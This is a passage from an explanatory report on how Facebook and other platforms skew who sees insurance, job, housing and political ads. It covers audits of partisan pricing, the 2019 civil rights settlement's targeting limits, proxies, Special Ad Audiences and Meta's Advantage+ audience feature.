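The Chamber warns that businesses would respond by advertising less, leaving consumers of all ages with less information. As evidence, it cites a study in which online display ads became 65% less effective at changing people's stated intention to buy after European privacy rules took effect. Those rules limited many kinds of personal data, so removing only age might have a much smaller effect. An insurer could still advertise on a website for new parents without asking anyone's age.

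### Meta's 2025 change

For years, Facebook's restrictions on insurance ads left out age and sex. A 2018 settlement with Washington State barred it from excluding people from insurance ads by race, national origin, sexual orientation, disability and several other characteristics, but not by age or sex. Civil rights groups complained in the ACLU's *Liapes Brief of Amici Curiae* (2023) that lawsuits had made Facebook change its targeting tools but had not ended age and gender targeting of insurance ads.

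Meta later announced that it would expand its Special Ad Categories to financial products and services in early 2025. According to Imana and colleagues, the plan included insurance, and Meta would also apply the VRS to these ads. Their account describes a planned change, so it does not show how Meta has delivered insurance ads since.

If insurance ads now follow the same targeting rules as US job ads, insurers can no longer exclude women or people over 45, and they can't use Lookalike Audiences. Under those rules, none of the three life insurance ads that Liapes named could run with the settings she described. The VRS should also reduce any remaining skew by sex or estimated race.

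Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) would not correct a skew by age, because it does not measure age. Meta's algorithm could still show a life insurance ad mostly to people in their thirties, even if the insurer had targeted every adult.

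## Do platforms steer political ads toward people who already agree?

The best experiment on the question found that in 2019 Facebook showed a candidate's ads mostly to voters of the candidate's own party and charged more to reach the other side. Studies of real campaigns have since found lopsided audiences and unequal prices in several countries, but they can't fully separate the effects of the platform's choices from those of the parties' choices. When European parties ran identical ads, the price gaps were much smaller.

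### Ads for Trump and Sanders

Five of the six researchers behind *Discrimination through optimization* later tested political ads. In *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2021) registered as political advertisers and spent over $13,000 on Facebook ads, mainly ones for Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. When the researchers designed the experiment in July 2019, Trump and Sanders had each spent more on Facebook ads than any other major candidate in their party. Most of the test ads copied ones the campaigns had run.

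Facebook doesn't tell advertisers which party an ad's viewers support, so the researchers inferred it from media markets and flipped lists of North Carolina voters, the same method used to infer race in the 2019 audit. They made four lists and trimmed each one until Facebook estimated that it contained about the same number of daily users from each party.

Each ad had a budget of $20 a day and was set up to get clicks. Democrats made up 69% of the audience for the Sanders ad and 39% of the audience for the Trump ad. They made up 47% of the audience for a neutral ad that ran at the same time and encouraged people to vote, according to the longer 2019 version of *Ad Delivery Algorithms*.

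The skew disappeared when the researchers replaced ordinary voters with people who had donated to a campaign. This is odd, because donors are presumably the strongest partisans. The researchers suggest that Facebook knew too little about these people to judge which ads would interest them. The donor test also used two lists instead of four, so it was more likely to miss a moderate skew.

In nine further tests, the researchers used an option Facebook offered at the time to target people it thought likely to engage with liberal or conservative political content. They targeted both groups in the same area and asked Facebook to maximize reach instead of clicks. In every test, liberals made up a larger share of the audience for the Sanders ad than for the Trump ad.

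The gap tended to be smaller when the two groups together had more than 10,000 daily users. The researchers suspect that in a small group, Facebook soon runs out of people on the other side who might like the ad. If so, the problem is worse for town council campaigns than for presidential ones.

### The price of reaching the other side

A campaign may be willing to pay extra to reach its opponents' supporters. To find out how much more this costs, Ali and colleagues ran a Sanders ad and a Trump ad for a week in August 2019. Each ad targeted two groups of over 30,000 people, one liberal and one conservative, with a budget of $100 a day for each group. The researchers asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible and to show the ad to each person at most once a week, which forced Facebook to go through the whole group.

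The table shows what happened among conservatives on the first day. The figures for the neutral ad come from the 2019 version.

| Ad | Conservatives reached | Price per 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | 7,588 | $10.98 |
| Neutral | 6,584 | $12.65 |
| Sanders | 4,772 | $15.39 |

When both ads targeted the same conservatives on the same day, the Sanders ad cost 40% more per impression than the Trump ad. Among liberals, the Trump ad cost more. The neutral ad cost about the same in both groups, so conservatives were not harder to reach in general.

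By the end of the week, the Trump ad had reached 21,792 conservatives and the Sanders ad 17,964, or 18% fewer. The difference in cost was larger among liberals. Reaching 1,000 of them cost $21 with the Sanders ad and over $40 with the Trump ad.

Both ads became more expensive to deliver as the week went on, presumably because Facebook started with the people who were cheapest to reach. In the 2019 version, showing the Sanders ad to the first 1,000 conservatives cost about $10. After it had reached 10,000 of them, reaching another 1,000 cost about $37.

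According to the 2021 paper, a campaign trying to reach the other side paid between 2 and 3.5 times as much as its rival. The weekly totals suggest a smaller penalty for the conservative group. If both ads spent their full $700, the Sanders ad cost an average of $39 per 1,000 conservatives and the Trump ad $32, a difference of about 21%. That figure understates the penalty, because the Trump ad went on to reach almost 4,000 more people, who were probably the most expensive to reach. The size of the penalty therefore depends heavily on the group and on how one compares the costs.

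Two campaigns can pay different prices to reach the same person because Facebook, as it told advertisers at the time, subsidized relevant ads in its auctions. Suppose the best rival ad is valued at 2 cents for one impression on a conservative user. If Facebook adds 0.9 cents to the value of a Trump ad because it expects the ad to be relevant to that user, the Trump campaign wins with any bid above 1.1 cents. If Facebook adds only 0.4 cents to a Sanders ad, the Sanders campaign has to bid more than 1.6 cents to win. The difference is about $5 over 1,000 impressions.

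### One ad with two hidden pages

Conservatives may have reacted badly to the Sanders ad, for instance by hiding it, and Facebook may have raised the price in response. To rule this out, Ali and colleagues needed ads that looked the same to users but different to Facebook.

The researchers made an ad with an American flag that urged people to register to vote, and ran two versions of it. Each linked to a page on a website they controlled. People who clicked on either version went straight to a government website. But Facebook's software also visits the pages that ads link to, and the researchers' server sent it content from Trump's campaign website for one version and from Sanders's for the other.

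The ads ran for two days in one city and targeted 3,000 liberals and 3,600 conservatives. Liberals made up a larger share of the audience for the version that Facebook associated with Sanders than for the one it associated with Trump. Showing the ad to the first 1,000 conservatives cost 1.4 times as much for the "Sanders" version as for the "Trump" version. Among liberals, the "Trump" version cost 1.4 times as much.

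Users saw the same flag and text in both versions, so they had no reason to react differently, and both versions faced the same competition from other advertisers. Only the hidden page differed, so Facebook must have used that page's content to decide who saw the ad and what it cost. The 2019 audit's test with nearly invisible pictures supported the same conclusion about images.

As in that audit, Facebook's predictions may rest on responses to earlier ads and may well be accurate. But the result means two candidates running the same ad about a new bus route could pay different prices because of what else is on their websites.

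All of these results come from the researchers' own ads for two candidates. A second advertising account gave similar results, but neither account had the history of a real campaign. The small budgets are less of a problem than they seem, since 82% of political ads on Facebook spent less than $100, according to research cited in the 2019 version.

### What German parties got for their money

An experiment can prove that Facebook caused a skew, but only for the ads in the experiment. Records of real campaigns cover a whole election, but they are much weaker evidence about causes because the parties choose different messages, audiences and goals.

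*Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Bär, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 81,549 ads from the six main parties and their candidates in Germany's federal election of September 2021. The ads cost €9.8 million and produced more than 1.1 billion impressions. Meta gives approved researchers data on how political advertisers targeted their ads, so the team could compare the audience each party targeted with the audience its ads reached.

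The far-right AfD reached about 13% more men than it had targeted. The Greens reached 5% more women and 8% fewer men. The other four parties reached fewer women than they had targeted. Every party except the AfD reached a younger audience than it had targeted.

The results for the AfD and the Greens are consistent with Meta steering ads toward likely supporters, since the AfD relies more on male voters and the Greens on female ones. But the comparison covers only the age and sex settings, and 72% of the ads also used other kinds of targeting, such as interests or lists of people. If the AfD uploaded a list of mostly men, its ads would reach mostly men even if it left the sex setting open to everyone.

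Parties also paid very different prices. The average ad got 127 impressions per euro, but the Greens averaged 36, the pro-business FDP 182 and the AfD 203. Bär and colleagues suggest that Green voters cost more to reach because they have higher incomes, and that the AfD's provocative messages attract attention. The parties may also have had different goals for their ads, which Meta's public archive does not record. An ad that seeks donations usually costs more per impression than one that seeks views.

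To account for some of these differences, the researchers trained a model to predict each ad's impressions per euro from its targeting, timing, content and other features. The AfD's impressions exceeded the prediction by about 2% of the average ad's total, and the FDP's exceeded it by about 10%. The researchers conclude that the algorithm favors populist parties, but the FDP is not populist and had the larger advantage. They also gave the model the party that placed each ad, so its predictions could already include a party's usual advantage. That makes the gap between actual and predicted impressions weak evidence for or against favoritism.

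In *How Algorithms Shape the Distribution of Political Advertising*, Papakyriakopoulos, Tessono and colleagues (2022) analyzed more than 800,000 Facebook and Google ads from the 2020 US election. They found signs that the platforms charged campaigns different rates for the same regions and demographic groups, but described the data as too noisy and incomplete for firm conclusions. Facebook's public archive showed who had seen an ad but not whom the campaign had targeted, while Google's showed the targeting but not who had seen the ad.

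An analysis of ten elections in India found that Facebook charged the governing BJP less than its rivals in nine of them (reported in Jensen 2026, *Who decides which political ads you see online?*). A large party might pay less because many users like its ads, so the price difference alone does not show that Facebook favored the BJP for any other reason.

### The same ad from different parties

If several parties run the same ad, their messages can't explain a difference in price. *The Cost of Reach* describes such a test with three Dutch parties before the March 2022 municipal elections. The parties placed 135 identical ads on their official Facebook and Instagram accounts, aimed at nine audiences.

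One party paid 9% to 11% less than the others to reach 1,000 people. Parties did not always pay less for the audiences that suited them best, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Women, people aged 18 to 24 and people with less education cost more to reach. The higher price for women fits Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation of why women saw fewer ads for science careers.

*United in Diversity, Divided by Algorithms?*, by Votta, Kruschinski and colleagues, reports a later, larger test with 30 parties in eight countries before the European Parliament election of June 2024. The parties ran 630 ads encouraging people to vote, each with a budget of €1 a day.

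For the same ad, the prices paid by parties in the same country differed by 4% on average. The largest gap, 27%, was between two parties in Flanders. Parties paid slightly less when an ad's audience resembled their voters in age and sex, but this link was weak and not always statistically significant. Accounts that had spent more in the past tended to pay higher prices, the opposite of what one would expect if Facebook gave its biggest political customers a discount.

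The average price gap of 4% is far smaller than the 40% premium for Sanders over Trump. The two results are compatible because the European ads carried the same nonpartisan message and differed mainly in who had placed them. The American ads had different messages and linked to different pages, and the researchers targeted audiences with clear political leanings. Facebook therefore seems to respond more to what an ad is about than to which party pays for it. A budget of €1 a day may also hide differences, since it buys only the cheapest impressions.

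### Men, women and the far right

In the most recent large study, *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) collected over 110,000 real Facebook and Instagram ads from 25 countries in the same European election. They focused on ads that did not target either sex and compared populist parties with other parties, accounting for the country, the ad's tone, pictures and timing, the ages it targeted and other factors.

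Ads from populist parties reached audiences with a male share about 3 percentage points higher. The paper's summary reports the difference in male share as 6 points, but the researchers measured the share of men minus the share of women. If an audience goes from 54% men and 46% women to 57% men and 43% women, that measure rises by 6 points, while the share of men rises by only 3.

On the same measure, ads from far-right parties scored 7.0 points higher than ads from centrist parties, and ads from far-left parties scored 7.4 points lower. Some national differences were much larger. In Sweden, before adjustment for other factors, men made up 71% of the audience for far-right ads and 44% of the audience for far-left ads.

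The study shows that men and women saw somewhat different election campaigns, but the team acknowledges that it cannot prove the algorithm caused this. It had no data on targeting by interest, location or uploaded list, so a far-right party might have reached mostly men because it targeted its existing supporters.

Results from New Zealand are more extreme, probably because the parties themselves chose to target ads by sex. Of more than 500 ads that the National Party ran on Facebook and Instagram in 2026, the broadcaster RNZ found 92 that only men had seen. Only women had seen 13 of the Greens' ads. Jensen cautions that Meta's algorithm may have contributed, but delivery alone rarely excludes one sex completely. Even the British mechanic ad that Facebook showed almost entirely to men had an audience that was 4% women.

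### How the harm differs from a missed job ad

A conservative who never sees a Sanders ad loses much less than a woman who never sees a job ad, because Sanders's views are easy to find in the news. The missing ad does more harm to the campaign that wanted to persuade the conservative, and perhaps to the election.

At the first-day prices in the 2019 experiment, $10,000 would buy about 910,000 impressions among conservatives for a Trump ad and 650,000 for a Sanders ad. The Sanders campaign would have trouble noticing the difference, because Facebook does not tell it what its rival pays or the politics of the people who see its ads. A campaign that targets a whole city might reasonably assume it is reaching a cross-section of the city's voters.

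The main US federal laws against discrimination in jobs, housing and credit do not cover political opinion. US radio and television stations must offer candidates for the same office airtime on equivalent terms, but this rule does not apply to online platforms. Ali and colleagues expect that the First Amendment, which strongly protects political speech, would block an attempt to extend it. They think it would be legally safer to require platforms to disclose more about how they deliver political ads.

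### Do campaigns want to reach opponents?

A defender of the platforms could say that most campaigns prefer to talk to their own supporters, and there is good evidence for this. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues used Meta's internal data from the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. They found that Democrats saw mainly Democratic presidential ads and Republicans saw mainly Republican ones.

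Campaigns themselves caused much of the skew toward people who already agreed. Ads that used data supplied by the advertiser, such as a list of supporters, accounted for 73% to 90% of presidential ad impressions on Facebook, depending on which ads count as presidential. Almost half of the impressions were for ads that asked for donations, and a campaign has little reason to ask people who oppose it for money.

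But Facebook still chose which people on a list saw an ad, and it built the Lookalike Audiences that some of the campaigns used. The study does not separate Facebook's choices from those of the campaigns. It found that when people saw ads from the other side, those ads were most often meant to persuade, so the campaigns were making some effort to win over opponents. Undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had already made up their minds.

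The researchers also removed all political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks. They found no detectable effect on turnout, polarization, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates, so the way Facebook distributed the ads probably did not decide the election. But most of the removed ads came from users' own side, so the experiment can't show what would have happened if people had seen more ads from the other side. The researchers add that ads might have a larger effect earlier in a campaign, or in a less polarized election with less news coverage.

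Another defense is that voters prefer relevant ads. Many Trump supporters would probably rather not see ads for Sanders, and showing them more may not help. The 2019 version of *Ad Delivery Algorithms* cites research in which people became more partisan after seeing messages from politicians they opposed. This is a reasonable argument for letting a campaign focus on its supporters, but a weak one for charging a campaign extra when it has asked to reach as many conservatives as possible. In that case the platform is working against the advertiser's request, and the voter has not expressed a preference.

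### Limits on political targeting

In late 2019, the chair of the US Federal Election Commission, Ellen Weintraub, urged platforms to stop campaigns from aiming ads at narrow groups, so that a broad public could hear political messages and respond. Google soon announced limits on how campaigns could target election ads, but they could still choose people by age, sex and location, and place ads beside particular topics or search terms.

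Nobody outside Google can tell whether these limits led to broader audiences. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues collected Google's political ads from the following year, but the company's archive did not show who had seen them.

In January 2022, Meta removed targeting options based on sensitive interests, including political beliefs, religion and sexual orientation, but campaigns could still upload lists of voters. The two identical-ad experiments in Europe and the 2024 election study all took place after this change and still found unequal prices or audiences. They have no matching data from before the change, so they can't show whether it helped. But the North Carolina experiment, which used voter lists and no interest categories, gives a reason to doubt that it did much. The share of Democrats still differed by 30 points between the audiences of the two candidates' ads.

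Limits on targeting may even increase the platform's influence. If a campaign can no longer pick out a narrow group, it has to target a broad one and let the algorithm choose who in that group sees the ad. An early summary of the Dutch experiment, *Investigating the Meta ad delivery algorithm with Dutch political parties*, warns that strict limits could be counterproductive for this reason.

The European Union's regulation on the Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising, which has applied since October 10, 2025, covers ad delivery as well as targeting. Platforms must label political ads and disclose who paid for them, how much they cost and how the advertiser targeted them, according to Digital Watch's *Meta to pull all political ads in EU* (2025). The regulation also requires platforms to get a person's explicit consent before using personal data to target or deliver political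 ads online, and it forbids profiling based on sensitive data such as political opinions. Bär, Pierri and colleagues note that the European Parliament had discussed making platforms show political ads to a random selection of the target audience.

The two largest sellers of online ads stopped selling political ads in the EU instead of complying with the rules. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop before the rules applied, according to PPC Land's *Extensive regulation kills digital political advertising in EU* (2025). Meta stopped on October 6, 2025. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta calls the requirements unworkable and says people will see less relevant content as a result.

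There is therefore no evidence of how either company would deliver political ads under the regulation. Parties can still post on Facebook and Instagram for free, but they can't pay to reach people who don't follow them. Jensen argues that small parties may suffer most, because they have few other cheap ways to reach voters. According to AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025), Google also deleted its records of seven years of political ads in Europe, which makes it harder for researchers to study even the ads it used to carry.

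## Why did removing targeting options leave the skew in place?

Since 2019, Facebook has not let US advertisers choose the age or sex of the people who can see housing, job and credit ads. This limits only what advertisers can ask for. Facebook itself chose the lopsided audiences for the lumber and cashier ads in *Discrimination through optimization*. Those ads did not target by sex, so the limit would have had no such targeting to remove.

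### What Facebook removed, and why

In 2016, reporters at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica bought a Facebook ad aimed at house hunters and used Facebook's settings to exclude anyone with an "affinity" for African American, Asian American or Hispanic people (ProPublica, 2017). Facebook said "ethnic affinity" described a person's interest in content about an ethnic community, not the person's own ethnicity. But federal law forbids housing ads that express a racial preference, and a landlord could use the setting to act on such a preference.

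That November, Facebook announced that housing, job and credit advertisers could no longer filter by ethnicity, according to *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016). A year later, ProPublica tried again with housing ads that excluded several protected groups, and Facebook approved every one within minutes, as FlowingData's *Facebook still allowed race exclusion for housing advertisers* (2017) reported. ProPublica also found that well-known employers, including Uber and Verizon Wireless, had placed job ads that excluded people by age and gender.

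Civil rights groups, a labor union, workers and consumers brought five legal actions against Facebook between 2016 and 2018. They settled all five in March 2019. Under the terms in ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019), Facebook agreed to several changes for housing, job and credit ads:

- Advertisers could no longer target by gender, age or "multicultural affinity", the new name for ethnic affinity.
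- They could not target by zip code and had to include everyone within at least 15 miles of a chosen point.
- They lost any other option that appeared to relate to a protected characteristic.
- Lookalike Audiences would ignore gender, age, religious views, zip codes and membership of Facebook groups.

The plaintiffs had challenged the tools that advertisers used to select an audience, and the settlement changed those tools. On algorithms more generally, Facebook promised only to work with researchers and civil rights groups to study possible "unintended biases". *Discrimination through optimization* appeared the following month.

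Meta extended the restrictions to Canada in December 2020 and to Europe in December 2021. In January 2025, it expanded them in the United States to cover other financial products as well as credit. Political advertisers have to label their ads, but the label doesn't restrict whom they can target.

### Advertisers still had proxies and lists

Facebook's first ban removed only one of more than a thousand targeting labels. In *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising*, Speicher, Ali and colleagues (2018) examined how a determined advertiser could use the rest to discriminate.

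The researchers compared how often a targeting option selects members of one group with how often it selects everyone else. Suppose 20% of Black users have a certain interest, but only 5% of other users do. The *representation ratio* for Black users is then 20 ÷ 5 = 4. A ratio of 1 means the option selects both groups equally often. They suggested calling an audience discriminatory if the ratio is above 1.25 or below 0.8, borrowing a rule of thumb that US lawyers use for hiring.

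The researchers used lists of North Carolina voters whose race they knew to calculate this ratio for the attributes Facebook had assigned to its users. For Black voters, the ratio was 7.1 for African American affinity and 6.4 for "very liberal" politics, so the political label was almost as good a proxy. An advertiser who wanted to avoid Black users could target people labeled "very conservative", where the ratio was 0.18.

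Facebook also let advertisers target people interested in particular magazines, websites and celebrities. Women made up 90% of the audience for the magazine *Marie Claire*, compared with 54% of US users. People with African American affinity made up 89% of the audience for BlackNews.com, compared with 16% of US users. Facebook's software suggested similar interests, so an advertiser could start from "Fox", whose audience was 37% conservative, and in six steps reach "The Sean Hannity Show", whose audience was 95% conservative.

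The settlement blocked most of these methods for housing, job and credit ads. Under Meta's current rules, those advertisers can't target people by behavior or demographics. They can use only approved interests to include people, and can't use interests to exclude them.

Uploaded lists are harder to police. Speicher and colleagues uploaded the names, locations and phone numbers of 10,000 women from the voter file as a Custom Audience. Facebook estimated that an ad could reach 7,000 of them, and it classified 91% of those as women. A list of 10,000 Black voters gave an audience of 6,300, about 83% of whom had the African American affinity label. Neither file contained a column for sex or race, so Facebook could not tell from the format how the researchers had chosen the names.

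A list can also be lopsided by accident. If the warehouse near Columbus uploads its past applicants and 85% of them are men, the ad will go mostly to men even if Facebook treats everyone on the list alike.

Meta announced in 2024 that certain customer lists would become ineligible for housing, job and financial ads from March 2025, then postponed the change, according to its *2024 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2024). By May 2026, its rules for these ads included a way to check whether a list was eligible.

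### A tool that ignores sex can still find men

To comply with the settlement, Facebook built a modified version of Lookalike Audiences called *Special Ad Audiences*. Advertisers still uploaded a list and Facebook looked for similar people, but it no longer considered their age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, school, zip code, or which sex they were interested in.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether this made a difference. They uploaded lists of 10,000 voters with a known make-up and had Facebook build two audiences from each list, one with each tool. To study gender and age, they ran the same ad for Google's search engine to both audiences in each pair. They could do this because Facebook did not check whether an ad declared as a job ad really was one.

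When the source list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the ad's audience with the Lookalike Audience and 91.2% with the Special Ad Audience. When the list contained only men, men made up over 99% and over 95%, respectively. The Special Ad Audience therefore included a few more people of the other sex, but far fewer than a random selection of Facebook users would have.

The results for age were similar. Either tool turned a list of people aged 18 to 24 into an audience with an average age of about 22. A list of people aged 65 and over produced audiences with an average age between 57 and 63, and the Special Ad Audiences were only slightly closer in age to the typical Facebook user.

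Facebook does not report the race or politics of an ad's viewers, so the researchers measured these by uploading further lists of up to 900,000 North Carolina voters from each group. They then used Facebook's estimates of audience size to work out what share of each large list belonged to the new audience.

| Source list | Group measured | Share in the Lookalike Audience | Share in the Special Ad Audience |
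|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Black voters | 61% | 62% |
| Black voters | White voters | 16% | 12% |
| White voters | White voters | 42% | 36% |
| White voters | Black voters | 17% | 10% |
| Democrats | Democrats | 52% | 42% |
| Democrats | Republicans | 32% | 26% |
| Republicans | Republicans | 50% | 47% |
| Republicans | Democrats | 28% | 25% |

When built from the list of Black voters, the Lookalike Audience included Black voters at 3.8 times the rate of white voters, and the Special Ad Audience included them at 5.1 times the rate. By this measure, the modified tool was slightly more skewed by race and about equally skewed by politics. But when Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the race test with 20 separate lists for each group, the modified tool produced a slightly smaller skew, so the difference in the table may be chance. Most members of these audiences were not on the voter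 lists, and the researchers describe the race results as suggestive, not conclusive.

They do not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement or of building the tool badly. A program can ignore a person's sex and still sort people by it, because many of their other traits are related to it. Suppose that 60% of men and 40% of women follow a certain page. Guessing a person's sex from that page alone would be right 60% of the time. With 101 such pages, all independent, guessing "man" for anyone who follows more than half would be right about 98% of the time. Real interests overlap, so each extra one adds less information, but a large platform has far more than 101 to draw on.

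Removing the most obvious proxies is therefore also not enough. In August 2019, the US housing department proposed a rule that would have helped companies defend their algorithms against claims of disparate impact. A company could do so by showing that its model predicted something legitimate and did not rely on protected characteristics or "close proxies" for them. None of the 101 pages is a close proxy for sex, yet together they identify it almost perfectly. Sapiezynski and colleagues argue that their results show the proposed approach is flawed.

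The researchers also imitated an employer that wants more people like its current staff. They generated over 12 million possible work e-mail addresses for Facebook employees, about 11,000 of which matched accounts, and built a Special Ad Audience from them. They built a second audience from random US phone numbers. When they ran a generic job ad to both, men made up 88% of the people it reached in the first audience and 54% in the second. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% and 15%, respectively.

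In *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*, Cormican (2022) announced that Meta would withdraw Special Ad Audiences. An employer could easily have assumed the tool was safe to use, since it was designed to prevent discrimination. Meta agreed to withdraw it for housing ads as part of a settlement with the US government, and chose to do the same for job and credit ads. Advertisers in these categories can't use ordinary Lookalike Audiences either.

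### Delivery comes after targeting

Even without uploaded lists or Lookalike Audiences, the platform has to pick which eligible people see an ad. Suppose the warehouse targets 1,000 men and 1,000 women and can afford to reach 500 people. Facebook's model predicts that people who follow a page about trucks are more likely to click on warehouse job ads. Of the 2,000 eligible people, 400 men and 100 women follow the page.

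If Facebook shows the ad to those 500 followers, the audience is 80% male. A man has a 40% chance of seeing the ad, compared with 10% for a woman. The model does not use anyone's sex, and it treats men and women who follow the page the same way. The warehouse never targeted by sex, so banning it from doing so does not change who sees the ad.

Facebook could stop using the truck page, but another signal might take its place. If 360 men and 110 women use a navigation app for truckers, the audience for an ad shown only to them would be 77% male.

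Nor would it be sensible to throw away everything related to sex. Suppose 3% of the page's followers click when they see the ad, compared with 1% of everyone else. The options would then compare as follows:

| Who sees the ad | Men | Women | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 followers of the page | 400 | 100 | 15 |
| 500 people chosen at random | about 250 | about 250 | 7.5 |
| The 250 likeliest clickers of each sex | 250 | 250 | 12 |

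Facebook can show an ad to equal numbers of men and women and still keep most of the clicks by choosing the people of each sex who are most likely to click. But it has to know each person's sex to do this. Platforms need such data to detect and correct a skew, even though advertisers could use it to discriminate.

Limits on targeting can give the platform more room to skew an ad. Suppose the warehouse could once limit its ad to the nearest neighborhood, where 250 men and 250 women live. With enough money to reach all 500, it would get an even split whatever Facebook predicted. Neighborhoods are often segregated by race, so there is good reason for a rule that makes the warehouse include everyone within 15 miles. But that rule raises the number of eligible people to 2,000, and the same budget now buys an audience that is 80% male.

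A larger budget would reduce the skew. If the warehouse could afford to reach 1,000 people, Facebook would run out of followers and have to show the ad to 500 others. If it chose those at random, they would include about 200 men and 300 women, and the whole audience would be 60% male. In *Discrimination through optimization*, real ads with higher budgets also reached a larger share of women.

The gaps between the Trump and Sanders ads were smaller in larger groups, which suggests that a broader audience does not always increase the skew. The size of the skew depends on how many people in each group are likely to click and how many people the advertiser can afford to reach.

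Sapiezynski and colleagues observed delivery skew after the settlement's changes. They advertised supermarket jobs and artificial intelligence jobs to the same Special Ad Audience, built from random phone numbers. The people who saw the supermarket ad were 72% women and mostly 35 or older, while those who saw the AI ad were 66% men and almost entirely under 35. Targeting can't explain this difference, but interest and qualifications might, because the jobs are so unlike each other.

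### Did the skew shrink after 2019?

No published study appears to have run the same ads before and after the 2019 change. The audience for supermarket ads was 85% female in the 2019 audit of job ads and 72% female in the test above, but the researchers used different ads and audiences in each, so the drop may have nothing to do with the settlement.

Later audits found that Facebook still skewed the delivery of job ads by sex, even when the jobs required similar skills. The limits therefore did not end the skew, though its size may have changed. Global Witness tested job ads before and after Meta extended its limits to Europe, but the ads and most of the countries differed, so the results are not directly comparable.

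The test of Special Ad Audiences is better evidence on one part of the settlement because it directly compared the old and new versions of a tool, and conditions on Facebook could hardly have changed between the two. A before-and-after comparison matters less than it might seem for the ban on age and sex settings. If an ad targeted everyone before 2019 and still does, the ban has not changed its settings, so any difference in its audience must have another cause.

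The comparison would be more useful for job ads as a whole. Suppose a tenth of employers excluded women in 2018 and none do now. Women would see more job ads than before, even if Facebook's algorithm had not changed. Meta could check this by comparing the audiences of all US job ads in the years around the settlement, but outsiders don't have the records.

### What the limits do prevent

An employer in the United States that declares a job ad on Meta can no longer limit it to one gender or an age range, as Uber and Verizon did. Meta's system returns an error and won't run the ad until the employer removes the setting. Meta also uses human reviewers and machine learning to look for advertisers who fail to declare such ads, but an undeclared job ad that both miss could still exclude women.

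Before the limits reached the UK, Facebook approved the test ad that Global Witness had set to exclude women. Deliberate exclusion is more complete than most delivery skew, because a garage that excludes women in its settings will reach none of them, however much it spends. The limits are therefore worth having, even though they leave most of the skew described in the audits in place.

### Can an advertiser correct the skew?

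Lambrecht and Tucker found that their ad for science careers reached more men than women. When they tried to run a campaign for women only, Facebook blocked it. They argue that rules against targeting by sex can stop an advertiser from fixing an imbalance it did not cause.

If the warehouse's ad reaches 600 men and 400 women, a second ad that reaches 200 more women would make the totals equal, but the current rules forbid this. The second ad would raise the warehouse's spending by 20%, or somewhat more if women cost more to reach.

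Facebook has a reason not to make an exception for ads that use gender targeting to correct an imbalance, because their settings are identical to those of an ad from an employer that wants only women. If Facebook allowed both men-only and women-only versions of a job ad, an employer could spend $1,000 on one and $1 on the other.

A rule could address this by judging the combined audience. Speicher and colleagues argue that regulators should judge an audience by who is in it, regardless of which settings the advertiser used. They apply this test to the people an advertiser targets, but it could also apply to the people who see the ad. The women-only ad would then pass if it brought the whole campaign closer to balance, and the $1 version would fail. The platform would have to count the audience, since the advertiser doesn't know how many people saw both ads.

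Under the present rules, an employer can still ask Facebook for reach instead of conversions, raise its budget or change the ad's picture. These changes affect who sees the ad only indirectly, and the employer would have to try them and watch what happened to its audience.

An employer that uploaded a list of women would still be choosing people by sex, just as if it had used the gender setting, and would have to show that its reason made this lawful.

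### Leaving the audience to the algorithm

The limits assume that advertisers choose their audiences, which is becoming less true. Meta now encourages them to use Advantage+ audience, a feature that lets its delivery system show ads to people outside the audience an advertiser has described. According to Meta's *Advantage+ audience*, the system still stays within limits on location, language and minimum age, and excludes anyone on the advertiser's exclusion lists, but it can go beyond other choices. In an ordinary campaign, if an advertiser enters an age range of 25 to 35, older people, including those 65 and over, are still eligible to see the ad.

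In June 2025, Meta made Advantage Plus audience the default for most new campaigns (*Marketing API changes to Advantage Plus audience behaviors*, 2025). It had previously kept the feature out of Special Ad Categories. *Meta's AI comes for housing and financial services ads*, an item in the advertising newsletter The Thread, reported that Meta was opening it to housing, job and financial ads. Those advertisers still could not target by age or gender.

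In July 2026, Meta changed how the feature works for these ads when advertisers use its programming interface. The feature is now on by default for new ads unless the advertiser has set firm limits on the audience, in which case the advertiser must choose whether to turn it on or off (Farah and Jain, 2026, *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0*). PPC Land's *Meta blocks 47 commerce endpoints as Graph API v26.0 lands today* (2026) describes this requirement as a small but meaningful safeguard. It makes the advertiser decide whether Meta may widen the audience, but it gives the advertiser no say in whom Meta then picks.

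In his post *Special Ad Categories and Algorithmic Targeting*, marketing consultant Jon Loomer asks how automated targeting could lead to discrimination, since one would expect the opposite. That expectation may be right for some ads. If the warehouse uploads a list of mostly male applicants, Advantage+ could bring in women who otherwise could not have seen the ad.

But it could also behave like the Special Ad Audiences that Meta withdrew. If the system looks for people who resemble the applicants, or who are likely to click for the same reasons, it may widen the audience mainly by adding more men. Meta does not explain how much weight the system gives to an uploaded list. An auditor could test this by advertising the same job to a list of men and a list of women, with Advantage+ on, and checking whether the two audiences still differed once most viewers came from outside the lists.

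Advantage+ should make little difference to an employer that already targets every adult within 15 miles, because it can't widen the location and everyone there is already eligible. Facebook was choosing which of those adults saw the employer's ads long before Advantage+ existed.

Targeting rules still matter where advertisers make their own choices, and new features could create ways around them. In October 2026, Meta introduced "creative audience pairing", which lets advertisers attach an age and gender to an individual ad or picture instead of to its whole ad group. The announcement in Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026) does not mention Special Ad Categories. If the feature worked for job ads, an employer might be able to show one vacancy to men and another to women while the overall audience remained open to everyone.

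## What happens when the delivery algorithm itself is corrected?

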